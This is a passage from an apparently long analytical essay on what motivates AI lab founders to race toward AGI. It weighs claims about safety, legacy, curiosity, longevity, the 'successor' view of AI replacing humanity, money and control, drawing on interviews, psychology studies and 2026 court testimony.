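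Not all founders make such a strong claim. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in June 2025 that Amodei thinks AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this an outrageous lie and denied ever saying anything like it. In 2026 he said that Anthropic lowers the chance of catastrophe more than it raises it, and that the trustworthy companies should together push the untrustworthy ones into adopting the same standards. Several founders could be right about a claim like this at once, since four out of five labs can be safer than the worst one. Whether that justifies starting another lab depends on how much the new lab speeds up the race, as in the formula for when a safer builder should enter.

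One founder may be right that his lab is the safest, since some lab is likely to be, and a careful founder shouldn't be dismissed because careless ones make the same claim. To find out, outsiders would have to test every lab's models under the same conditions and publish the results even if the lab objected. They could also look at what each lab did when caution put it at a disadvantage, and whether its rivals had faced the same choice and acted differently.

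Amodei offered evidence of this kind in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*. He said that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for about six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. Anthropic probably lost a great deal of publicity and business as a result. By contrast, *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* argues that the company's founders significantly sped up AI from the beginning and gave flawed safety reasons for doing so.

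These claims are compatible, because a lab can be more careful than its rivals and still make all of them go faster. Outside tests could help settle which lab is the most careful, but they would not measure how much each lab had sped up the field. They would also cover only today's models, while the founders' argument is about who should build superintelligence, perhaps with a rival a few weeks behind. A lab's good record under milder pressure is only a partial guide to how it would act then.

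### What it would cost to stop

A missionary founder may find it especially hard to see stopping as the responsible choice. Fauchart and Gruber's missionaries believed that responsible people act, and judged themselves by what their firms contributed to the world. Such a founder would see doing nothing while others build AGI badly as a moral failure. If he stopped, he would also have to consider that he might have made the world more dangerous by starting his lab.

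*Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), a study by the management scholar Barry Staw, suggests that people can invest more in a failing choice when they are responsible for it. Staw had 240 business students play executives who divided research money between two divisions of a company. When the division they had chosen did badly, they gave it an average of about $13 million of the next $20 million. Students who had not made the first choice, or whose choice had turned out well, gave less than $10 million on average. By this reasoning, a founder might find it harder than a hired chief executive to admit that a lab was a mistake. But the students were spending imaginary money, and some may have reasonably thought that a struggling division needed more help.

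A founder's departure also might not stop the company's work. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if Altman tried to shut OpenAI down, the company and its investor Microsoft would oppose him and might replace him with someone who would keep the money coming in. A founder who believes he is the most responsible person at the company would expect his replacement to be worse. He can apply the replacement argument to his own job as well as to his company, which gives him a reason to stay even after he begins to doubt the whole project.

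Employees who joined for the mission face a smaller version of this choice. When Roose visited Anthropic for the *New York Times* in 2023, he found workers so anxious about AI that they reminded him of restaurant staff who only wanted to talk about food poisoning. Some compared themselves to Robert Oppenheimer. Fear that the product might kill people is a reason to quit most jobs, but at a company that hires people because they take the danger seriously, employees can see that fear as proof that they are right for the work.

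Amodei said in the Bloomberg interview that he spends probably half his time talking to staff about Anthropic's culture, which he called "the core of who we are". He wants newcomers from large technology companies to learn how Anthropic works so that they don't recreate the places they came from. Such a culture could help employees resist commercial pressure. It could also make leaving more painful, because people who quit lose their colleagues and a flattering account of what they are doing with their lives.

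This kind of loyalty is hard to separate from self-interest. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. They may have believed that the mission depended on him, but they were also waiting for a sale of employee shares that his departure put at risk.

Research on zookeepers, another devoted workforce, suggests that a sense of mission can both tie people to an employer and turn them against it. *The Call of the Wild* (2009), by Stuart Bunderson and Jeffery Thompson, draws on interviews with 23 zookeepers and a survey of 982 more. Those who felt a calling to care for animals were more willing to give up pay and free time for the job. They also held their zoos to a stricter standard, and could react bitterly if they thought management had neglected its duty to the animals.

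Among employees of AI labs, Coxon resigned in protest, while most of the 1,386 who asked for help with a coordinated slowdown stayed at their companies. Amodei and Sutskever both left OpenAI after losing trust in its leaders, and each then founded another lab. They left many colleagues behind, but each could still think of himself as someone who would build AGI responsibly.

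## Legacy: being first, being remembered and leaving a successor

A founder who thinks of himself as the responsible builder may also want his work to outlast him, or want to be remembered for it after his death. People who say the founders want a legacy often include other motives, such as scientific curiosity or the hope of living for centuries. The table separates five wishes that are often confused.

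| Wish | What would satisfy it | Does it favor hurrying? | Could it survive human extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To discover | Learning how to build a mind | A little, since he must live to learn the answer | Only if he learned the answer first |
| To be first | Building AGI before anyone else | Yes | Yes, but nobody would be left to give him credit |
| To be remembered | Future people knowing what he did | Only if they forget whoever came second | No, unless a machine's memory counts |
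| To live long enough to benefit | AGI curing aging before he dies | Yes, and more so as he ages | No |
| To leave a successor | AI carrying on from humanity | Not in itself | Yes |

A discovery or a longer life would satisfy a founder while he was alive, so strictly speaking neither has to do with legacy.

### Technically sweet problems

At his security hearing in 1954, Robert Oppenheimer explained why he had stopped opposing work on the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 he had advised against a crash program, partly because the existing designs looked unworkable. Two years later, Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam came up with a much better design. Oppenheimer testified that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and you argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded. He said the same had been true of the atomic bomb.

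Geoffrey Hinton, who taught Sutskever, said much the same about AI. At a meeting in London that Raffi Khatchadourian described in *The New Yorker* in 2015, Hinton told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorize people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

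In May 2023, when Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, he told the *New York Times* that he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer when people asked why he worked on potentially dangerous technology. He now consoled himself with what he called "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't.

Hinton's 2015 answer is unusually good evidence of a motive because he passed over reasons that would have made him look better. It fits Rotblat's recollection that curiosity was the reason scientists most often gave for staying at Los Alamos. But Hinton has never run a frontier lab, and the founders have been less frank. When Altman paraphrased Oppenheimer in 2019, he chose the remark that technology happens because it is possible, which is not about enjoying the work.

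Hassabis comes closest. His old slogan for DeepMind, as Harris quotes it in the Singju Post transcript, was "first solve intelligence and then use that to solve everything else". In a 2022 podcast he said he would like to ask an AGI about the true nature of reality. His conduct is strong evidence that he wants to discover things. DeepMind spent years on AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and gave away its predictions for some 200 million of them. The work won Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

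Curiosity explains why someone would work on AGI better than why he would rush. Hassabis told the *Guardian* in 2025 that he would have preferred to keep AI in the lab for longer while researchers did more work like AlphaFold. A curious person has some reason to want the answer in his lifetime, but little reason to mind if a rival finds it a month earlier.

### Wanting to be first

Scientists care about being first. Robert Merton, who studied multiple discoveries, asked in a 1957 paper why scientists who professed humility fought so bitterly over who had found something first. When Newton and Leibniz disputed who had invented calculus, Newton, as president of the Royal Society, packed the committee that judged the case and secretly wrote its report. Darwin wrote in 1856 that he rather hated the idea of writing for priority, but would certainly be vexed if anyone published his ideas before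 him.

Merton noticed that bystanders with nothing to gain often joined these fights over priority, so he did not attribute the fights to unusual vanity among scientists. In his view, scientists learn from their profession to want priority, because recognition for original work is the main reward it offers.

The scientists in Merton's cases wanted credit for discoveries that someone else was about to make, or had already made. So a founder could sincerely believe that AGI is inevitable and still badly want to be the one who builds it.

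Musk has given the clearest evidence of wanting credit, though for founding a lab rather than for inventing AGI. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026) quotes him testifying, "I came up with the idea, the name, recruited the key people". He added that he had taught them everything he knew and provided all the initial funding. But his lawsuit gave him a reason to stress his contribution, and testimony from 2026 is weak evidence that he wanted credit in 2015.

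Some evidence also counts against this motive. If Amodei is right that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for about six months, he gave up a chance to release the first famous chatbot. In his 2015 email, Altman asked only for "someone other than Google" to build AI first.

A founder who wants the glory of being first will hurry, and so will one who thinks his rivals are dangerous. But if a rival they both trusted were about to win, the founder who cared only about safety would be relieved and might offer to help. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to stop competing with, and start helping, a careful, well-intentioned project that comes close to building AGI first. No lab has yet stopped competing with another for this reason, so nobody knows how the founders would react.

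### Being remembered

The founders have said little about how they want to be remembered. Altman once pointed out to the journalist Cade Metz that he and Oppenheimer share a birthday, which suggests he has at least imagined himself as a comparable figure. But in a 2019 essay on success, he wrote that the most successful people he knew worked "to impress themselves". He thought only this kept people going once money and status stopped being fun. If he was also describing himself, he may not care much what later generations think of him.

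Musk seems to care more about having a lasting effect than about fame. He told the court that SpaceX was "life insurance for life as we know it" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He has talked about making humanity a multiplanetary species for more than twenty years, so he did not invent this for the trial. This is good evidence that he wants to affect the distant future, but it is about rockets rather than AGI.

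The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed survivors of Hiroshima in 1962, offered a theory of why people want such things. He thought people cope with the knowledge of death by feeling connected to something that will outlast them, and called this feeling symbolic immortality. A person can get it from having children, religion, creative work, nature, or moments so intense that time seems to stop. Building AGI would count as creative work, and perhaps also as an intense experience.

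Lifton thought nuclear weapons were so disturbing partly because a war could destroy everything that makes people feel they will live on, including any descendants or readers. By that reasoning, a founder who hopes to live on through his work should fear extinction more than someone who never thinks about posterity. Lifton's theory therefore does not imply that people who want symbolic immortality will gamble with extinction.

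Experiments on legacy suggest the same. Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015) recruited 312 Americans online for *How Will I Be Remembered?* and randomly assigned some to write a short essay about what they wanted future generations to remember them for. The others wrote nothing. Everyone then answered questions about climate change and said how much of a possible $10 bonus they would give to an environmental charity.

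The people who had written about their legacy offered $3.34 on average, compared with $2.31 for the others. They also intended to do slightly more for the environment (3.05 against 2.73 on a six-point scale) and expressed slightly more concern about climate change. In a pilot study with 245 other people, the quarter who cared most about their legacy offered $3.41, compared with $1.75 for the quarter who cared least.

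The essay writers were asked to think about ways they would have a positive impact, which may have made them generous whether or not they cared about being remembered. Because the comparison group wrote nothing, any essay about the future might have had the same effect. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a much larger study in 2024, with nearly 60,000 people in 63 countries. Writing a letter for a child to read decades later raised support for climate policies by 2.6 percentage points, but neither this exercise nor any other in the study got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees.

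Thinking about death may also encourage people to keep future generations in mind, according to a study by Kimberly Wade-Benzoni of Duke University and her colleagues, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Reminders of Mortality Increase Concern for Environmental Legacy*.

This evidence is modest, but it counts against the idea that wanting a legacy makes people reckless. In follow-up experiments, Zaval and colleagues found signs that thinking about legacy changes behavior only when people feel some control over the future, as founders surely do. But the participants could help future people by giving money away, and none had to choose between doing something famous and keeping other people safe. A founder who cares about future generations might also decide that AGI is the best thing he could leave them.

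### Living to see AGI, and living longer because of it

In June 2025, Musk said that even if AI turned out badly, he would at least like to be alive to see it arrive. He offered this only as a consolation, after saying that AI would most likely be good. Wanting to see AI arrive is different from wanting a legacy, because the wish ends when he dies. It also doesn't explain why he builds AI, since he could watch someone else do it. He gave a separate reason for building it, that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. The remark about being alive to see AI is strong evidence of curiosity and some resignation, but only weak evidence of why he founded xAI.

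Other founders may hope that AGI will keep them alive. In 2018 *MIT Technology Review* reported that Altman had put down a $10,000 deposit with Nectome, a start-up that hoped to preserve people's brains so that someone could one day upload their minds. He later put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which aims to add ten years to healthy human life. Amodei suggested in his 2024 essay that AI might help double the human lifespan. This is good evidence that both men take much longer lives seriously. But neither has said that he would accept a greater risk to everyone to live longer himself, and Amodei talks about other people's illnesses, especially his father's. Musk has argued against trying to make people live for a very long time, because he thinks societies would get stuck with old ideas.

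In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out when people who want to live longer should prefer superintelligence to be launched. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because a superintelligence might cure aging and most diseases.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let *x* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true when *x* is below about 97 percent.

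That figure is so high because the model compares launching now with never launching and assumes an enormous gain in lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent. When Bostrom lets safety improve over time, the best choice is often a delay, typically of a few months or years. Under many assumptions, he favors moving quickly until AGI is ready, then pausing briefly before using it widely.

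Bostrom points out that, other things being equal, people who are old or ill should want superintelligence sooner, because they may not live to see it if it comes later. Mironov (2026), in *Motivations and incentives around AGI*, illustrates this with two invented options for people who care only about their own lives. The bottom two rows of the table are calculated from his figures, assuming that the 30-year-old will otherwise live through the wait, and that the 75-year-old has a 90 percent chance of living another 3 years and a 30 percent chance of living another 15.

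| | AGI in 3 years | AGI in 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AGI kills everyone | 20% | 5% |
| Chance that it cures aging if it doesn't | 20% | 20% |
| 30-year-old's chance of living to be cured | 16% | 19% |
| 75-year-old's chance of living to be cured | 14% | 6% |

The 30-year-old does better by waiting. The 75-year-old more than doubles his chance of a cure by hurrying, but he also runs an 18 percent risk that AGI will kill him when he could have expected to live about ten more years. That risk shortens his life by roughly 1.8 years on average, while waiting shortens it by almost nothing. Hurrying is worthwhile for him if the cure would add more than about 20 years to his life.

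The founders range in age from their late thirties to Musk's 55. With these numbers, hurrying improves someone's chance of a cure only if their chance of surviving the extra 12 years is below 84 percent. The average American man's chance drops below that in his mid-fifties, and a rich man's does so later. So most of the founders would have a selfish reason to wait if they believed waiting would make AGI safer. If the risk stayed at 20 percent however long they waited, even the 30-year-old would do slightly better by hurrying.

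An older person may also care about other people, and Bostrom gives the example of someone who would choose a later date for superintelligence for the sake of a grandchild. Häggström, who was 58 when he wrote *Full speed ahead* and would like to reach 65, replies there that he finds Bostrom's case for speed abhorrent. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a critic expected people to quote the calculation as a general argument for acceleration. Bostrom answered that he was examining only one part of ethics, the interests of people now alive, and would not endorse that standpoint all things considered.

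Selfishness could still matter a great deal if the person deciding is old or ill. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk than would be best for humanity. It infers that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the risk.

### Larry Page's quarrel with Musk

The best-known story about the successor view, that AI could acceptably take humanity's place, concerns Larry Page of Google. Almost everything known about Page's side comes from other people.

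In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) recounts an argument he heard between Page and Musk. He describes Page as an eloquent believer in "digital utopianism" who worried that fear of AI would delay a wonderful future. Page accused Musk of being a "specieist", someone who treats certain life forms as inferior just because they are made of silicon. In a later *New York Times* account, quoted in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would then compete for resources and the best would win.

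Musk's own version is harsher. According to Dawn, he testified in 2026 that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page "said that would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". He had told the television host Tucker Carlson in 2023 that Page wanted "basically a digital god" as soon as possible, Futurism reported. Page has not publicly confirmed or denied Musk's account, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Larry Page?*.

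The insult is well supported, because Tegmark described it years before Musk sued OpenAI. The evidence for the remark about extinction is Musk's own account. In the *New York Times* version, Page expected people to merge with machines, and someone could hope for that without thinking human extinction would be fine.

Musk also testified that the insult was the reason OpenAI exists, but this is hard to reconcile with the dates. The *New York Times* places the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, and Roytburg also dates it to 2015. Altman had already emailed Musk his proposal for an AI lab on May 25 that year. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, as summarized by Fortune (2023), places the fight at a birthday celebration in 2013. Shortly afterward, Musk urged Hassabis not to sell DeepMind to Google and told him that "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". The men may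 well have argued more than once. Musk's distrust of Page probably helped bring about OpenAI, but an insult in the summer of 2015 could not have given Altman the idea.

Page was running Google when it bought DeepMind, though he never led a frontier lab. He and his co-founder, Sergey Brin, still hold most of the votes in Alphabet, Google's parent company.

### The argument for a successor

Some respected researchers shared Page's view. The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which, Tegmark writes, inspired a generation of digital utopians. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by trial and error, defended the idea at a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Musk, Hassabis, Legg and Sutskever attended, so several founders knew of the successor view before OpenAI existed.

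In a talk that year, Sutton imagined AIs killing everyone and wondered whether it would be "so bad" if intelligent life did not end with humans. He said that other species had come before us and that it was arrogant to think ours should last forever. In 2023 he told an audience in Shanghai that "we should not resist succession".

Sutton set out his reasoning in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

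1. Humanity has no single government or shared view that could control what everyone does.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power.

Sutton concluded that AIs or technologically enhanced humans will inevitably succeed us. Even if all four premises are true, they don't show that this would be good. He knows this, and he suggests that people can choose to be proud of AIs, as parents are of their children.

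The comparison with children ignores that parents do not usually expect their children to kill them. Parents also know that their children have feelings, while nobody knows whether a superintelligence would experience anything. If it didn't, a universe full of such machines would contain nobody to enjoy it. A defender of Sutton could reply that conscious machines are possible, and that being made of silicon does not make a mind matter less. But someone who accepts both points can still object to killing the minds that already exist.

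*Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes a psychological objection that Eliezer Yudkowsky made in 2006. He wrote that people who would never dream of hurting a child hear about the end of humanity and say that perhaps the species doesn't deserve to survive. He thought they were reacting to an abstract description and had stopped picturing the people in it.

Musk rejected the successor view in his quarrel with Page. In 2014 he had written that he hoped humans were not just "the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. Altman used the same image in a 2017 essay, "The Merge", writing that people could either start up digital intelligence and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it. He thought merging was probably the best case. In November 2026 he and Brockman went further and said they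 would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

Amodei, Hassabis, Legg and Sutskever signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Signing it is hard to reconcile with welcoming a successor that kills everyone, but a signatory could still favor a peaceful handover. Sutskever's position is the least settled. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he suggested that it might be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life than one that cares only about humans, since the AI itself would be sentient. Patel pointed out that most sentient beings would then be AIs, and Sutskever conceded that caring about sentient life might not be the best criterion.

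Some founders hope that humans will merge with AI, which makes it harder to say who holds the successor view. Musk told the court that Neuralink, his brain-implant company, aims for "AI-human symbiosis", and Page apparently expected a merger too. They seem to have differed most over whether to side with humans or AI if the merger failed.

### AGI as a religion

Several scholars have seen a religion in the talk of digital gods and endless life. The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western inventors, from the Middle Ages to modern AI researchers, have often hoped to recover the perfection that humanity lost with Adam. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared the writings of Moravec and other futurists with Jewish and Christian apocalypses in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found in both an alienation from the present world and the expectation of a new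 one in which the saved have better bodies. He also thought that such promises helped robotics attract money and prestige.

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres tied the pursuit of AGI to a group of movements that they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They traced these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argued that all promise a utopia full of improved beings.

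Altman wrote in 2013 that the most successful founders are on a mission to create "something closer to a religion", and find at some point that a company is the easiest way to do it. This could support this kind of reading, but he was describing start-ups in general, two years before OpenAI was founded.

AGI does resemble salvation, which may help explain why some people devote their lives to it, but the resemblance does not show that their predictions are wrong. People hoped to fly like angels long before there were airplanes. The skeptics who mocked the expected arrival of superintelligence as "the rapture of the geeks", a phrase Tegmark records, were often also sure that human-level AI was centuries away.

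Almost anyone can also make the charge against an opponent. Amodei, for example, used the word "quasi-religious" about people who think doom is certain. Gebru and Torres's label also covers people who want opposite things. Many rationalists and effective altruists have spent years trying to slow AGI down, and Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known rationalist, wants governments to ban it. Gebru and Torres can answer that warnings about a godlike AI also make it sound worth building, which is partly how DeepMind and OpenAI came about. But this is evidence of the movements' influence, not of what any founder believes in private.

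### Could extinction satisfy a builder's ego?

Tristan Harris has made the most extreme claim about legacy. In the November 2025 interview where he repeated his friend's hearsay about AI executives, he imagined three outcomes for a builder. If the AI is safe and obedient, the builder becomes "God and emperor of the world". If it is benevolent but beyond his control, it runs the world well enough. If it is neither obedient nor benevolent, it kills everyone, but the builder is still the one who "birthed the digital God that replaced all of humanity". Harris said there was "kind of ego in that", according to the Singju Post transcript.

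He used this to explain why AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. Leaders on both sides of the Cold War saw nuclear war as the worst outcome, which gave them a reason to sign treaties. If extinction by AI is less than the worst outcome for the people building it, they have less reason to cooperate. His argument needs four premises:

1. The builder thinks AGI is inevitable, so he doesn't blame himself for the deaths.
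2. He would still take pride in having built it.
3. That pride does not depend on anyone being alive to admire him.
4. It is strong enough to change what he does.

The first two premises seem to conflict, since the builder can't claim much credit for AGI if it was coming anyway, but people can evidently hold both attitudes at once. Merton's scientists fought for credit for discoveries that others were about to make.

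The third premise is the weakest. According to ancient writers, Herostratus burned down the temple of Artemis at Ephesus so that people would remember his name, which could only work if the Greeks survived the fire. Someone who wants people to remember him fails if there are no people left. The AI might keep a record of its maker, but it is hard to see why that would comfort him unless he cared what the AI thought. The premise makes more sense for someone who holds the successor view and wants only to have had an effect, since he might be content to die knowing what he had started. But most of the founders have rejected the successor view.

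The fourth premise requires a great deal of pride. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a builder values success at 100, extinction at −100 and not building AGI at 0. He will go ahead if the risk of extinction is below 50 percent. If pride makes extinction only a tenth less bad to him, at −90, the limit rises to just under 53 percent. For the limit to reach 67 percent, pride would have to make everyone's death, including his own and his family's, half as bad to him, at −50.

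No founder has said anything like this on record. Musk came closest when he said he wished to be alive to see it, but he spoke of watching and did not say he would be proud. Page's alleged remark was about the value of AI, not his own part in creating it. Harris illustrated the idea with an imaginary version of the head of DeepSeek and did not quote anyone.

Harris himself doesn't seem to rely much on the claim. Later in the same interview, he said that the people running these companies all care about humanity on some level. Five months afterward, in a conversation published by The Singju Post (2026), he called the arms race between the companies "the only story that matters".

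## Money, power and selection as rival explanations

Companies can race one another even if nobody in them cares about legacy or feels a duty to humanity. Airlines and chipmakers race because the winners make money and the losers go out of business. If money and power explain the AI race equally well, we may not need the founders' beliefs and characters to explain it.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that several motives were at work. According to the record on openparliament.ca, he listed the belief that somebody else will build AGI anyway, "the desire to make tons of money" and, for some people, a wish to see AI replace humanity. He did not say how much each motive matters.

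### Brockman's journal and the founders' fortunes

Musk's lawsuit produced unusually private evidence of how one OpenAI founder thought about money. Greg Brockman has kept a journal since 2010, and Cohen reports in *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* that Brockman testified he wrote it for himself. In the late summer of 2017, while OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* reproduces this line and several others. Brockman thought accepting Musk's terms would ruin "our ability to choose" and "the economics". That November he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

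The first figure was more realistic than it sounds. Brockman and Sutskever had proposed that each of them get 11 percent of the new company and Musk a bare majority, according to Local News Matters. On those terms, Brockman would have become a billionaire once the company was worth about $9 billion.

Musk's lawyers picked these lines from hundreds of pages. The judge who quoted them was deciding only whether the case should go to trial, so she had to read the evidence in the way most favorable to Musk. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reprints longer extracts, in which money is one concern among several. Brockman worried about deceiving Musk and wrote that taking the nonprofit from him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". His first choice was a for-profit with a suitable control structure, followed by a well-funded nonprofit, and then quitting to start something else. But OpenAI's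 reply does not mention the line about $1 billion.

Brockman explained that line in May 2026, testifying that a billion dollars would have made all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. By then his stake was worth almost $30 billion, although he had put in no money, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) describes him as one of OpenAI's largest individual shareholders. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion, he conceded that he had not. According to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*, he said that his financial interests still came second to the mission and pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth as much as $200 billion.

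The journal is strong evidence that Brockman wanted to be very rich in 2017 and that this affected what he wanted OpenAI to become. It is much weaker evidence about why he helped found OpenAI two years earlier, because OpenAI was then a nonprofit and founding it was an unlikely way to make a billion dollars.

The trial ended without a ruling on whether Brockman and Altman had broken a promise or unjustly enriched themselves. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury deliberated for two hours on May 18 and found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the claims. Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS.

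Money is a weaker explanation for Altman. In May 2023 he told a Senate committee that he had no equity in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it. The next year, Bloomberg reported that the company was considering giving him 7 percent, a stake worth about $10 billion. According to Fortune (2024), he told employees that there were no plans for a "giant equity stake". *OpenAI may soon be the most valuable private company* (Burleigh, 2025) reported that in August 2025 he still had no equity and was earning $76,001 a year. At the $500 billion valuation that OpenAI then expected, 7 percent would have been worth $35 billion.

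Altman still had no stake in OpenAI in October 2026, when he told *Vanity Fair* that if the company's share price dropped, "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). He could say this more easily than most chief executives. Burleigh put his fortune at $1.9 billion, mostly from early investments in companies such as Uber, Airbnb and Reddit, and some of these investments can gain from OpenAI's success. Altman was one of Reddit's largest shareholders when it agreed in 2024 to license its content to OpenAI, although OpenAI said its independent directors had approved the deal. He could also accept a stake in OpenAI later. Still, someone who mainly wanted money would probably have insisted on one before the company was worth hundreds of billions.

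Amodei and his six co-founders own shares in Anthropic. In September 2025, when investors valued the company at $183 billion, *Forbes* estimated that each of the seven was worth about $3.7 billion. Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay that all of them had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. At the 2025 valuation, that would leave each with about $740 million, and nobody can force them to keep the pledge. Still, it would be a strange pledge to make if they had started the company mainly to get rich.

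Defenders of the founders often say that most of them were rich already or could have become rich more safely. Musk was a billionaire long before OpenAI existed. Sutskever earned about $1.9 million at OpenAI in 2016 and told the *New York Times* that he had turned down offers of several times as much. According to Cade Metz's 2021 book *Genius Makers*, DeepMind's founders would have made more for themselves by selling to Facebook than they did by selling to Google.

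These choices show that the founders wanted something besides money, but money may still have influenced them, particularly later, when the sums were much larger. Comparing the founders may be more useful. Altman has no stake, Amodei has promised to give most of his away, Hassabis is an executive at Google, and Musk is the world's richest person. If personal wealth drove the race, Altman would plainly be less eager to win it than the others, but he is not the least eager of them.

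Money could still drive a company whose leader doesn't care about it. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, puts the company's staff at about 4,000, so their stock compensation totals roughly $6 billion. An OpenAI chief executive who stopped development would destroy much of his employees' wealth.

### The fight to control OpenAI

The same papers contain at least as much about control as about money. In September 2017 Musk wanted 50 to 60 percent of the for-profit company's shares, according to a message from his associate Shivon Zilis that OpenAI published. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would "change quickly". He proposed, as his "min comfort level", a board that would grow to 12 or 16 members, on which he would eventually have a quarter of the influence.

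On paper, Musk was asking for control that would shrink, but Sutskever and Brockman doubted that he would let that happen. They reminded him that he had said he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he had also said he hated the job.

Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk wanted control of OpenAI to pass from him to his children after his death. OpenAI had made a similar claim that January, and added that Musk wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. Both accounts come from Musk's opponents in the lawsuit. Musk presented himself at the trial as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission.

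Altman was bargaining for power too. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi quotes a press account of a secret deal in which Brockman and Sutskever agreed to make Altman chief executive and he agreed to resign under certain conditions. If the account is right, Brockman and Sutskever made this deal without understanding why Altman wanted the title.

Noam Wasserman, a business scholar, has found that founders often have to choose between wealth and control. In his 2017 study of 6,130 American start-ups, companies whose founders still held the chief executive's job were valued 17 to 22 percent lower, as were those whose founders still controlled the board. He argued that founders who keep control find it harder to attract the money and people that make a company valuable. The cause could partly run the other way, since investors may not bother to demand control of a weak company.

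By this standard, Musk chose control. He left instead of accepting a smaller role, and OpenAI says he later turned down several offers of equity. Altman seems to have made a similar choice, since he has spent years running a company in which he owns no shares. Sutskever and Brockman at first leaned toward wealth. In their September 2017 email, they admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and that they had not pushed on control because they thought their equity was good enough. The admission is credible because it was embarrassing and they didn't need to make it.

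The start-ups Wasserman studied mostly made ordinary products, so founders who wanted control usually wanted to be the boss. A founder who fears what other people would do with AGI needs control to stop them. His wish for control therefore fits the replacement argument as well as it fits ambition, and he may not know which motivates him more.

One test of a founder's motives is whether he accepts limits that bind him as tightly as they bind everyone else. Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they would give up equity and personal control and make themselves "easily firable" if he would work with them. But when OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, Brockman quit in protest the same day. He may have thought the board was wrong, but any leader who is about to lose power can think that, so a limit that holds only when the leader agrees with it does little to constrain him.

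Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* examines the power of whole companies and compares the labs to colonial empires. She argues that they take resources that are not theirs, such as artists' and writers' work, and rely on badly paid labor, including Kenyan workers who earned less than $2 an hour to label disturbing text for OpenAI. She says they also employ so many of the field's researchers that they largely decide what the public learns about AI, and that they claim a civilizing mission in which a good empire must grow strong enough to defeat an evil one. She grants that they do not use the open violence of the colonial powers.

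Hao's comparison of AI labs to empires explains why each new lab founded to prevent a concentration of power has ended up concentrating power itself. The founders' own accounts tend not to explain this. The comparison is less useful for identifying motives. The people who ran the British Empire included profiteers, careerists and sincere missionaries, and the empire took land and labor whichever of them was in charge. Similarly, a lab could behave like an empire even if its founder only wanted to keep AGI away from Google.

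### Do the warnings sell the product?

Another cynical explanation is that founders warn of extinction because it is good for business. If they do not believe their own warnings, their decision to keep building is not puzzling.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's main AI research group and now invests in AI start-ups, lists ways to benefit from fear of AI. The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, his Halloween letter to readers, says that companies training large models have pushed governments to burden their competitors with regulation. Some entrepreneurs have used the danger to interest investors, on the theory that a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. Frightening claims also attract attention, and they let a company present its own product as the safe one.

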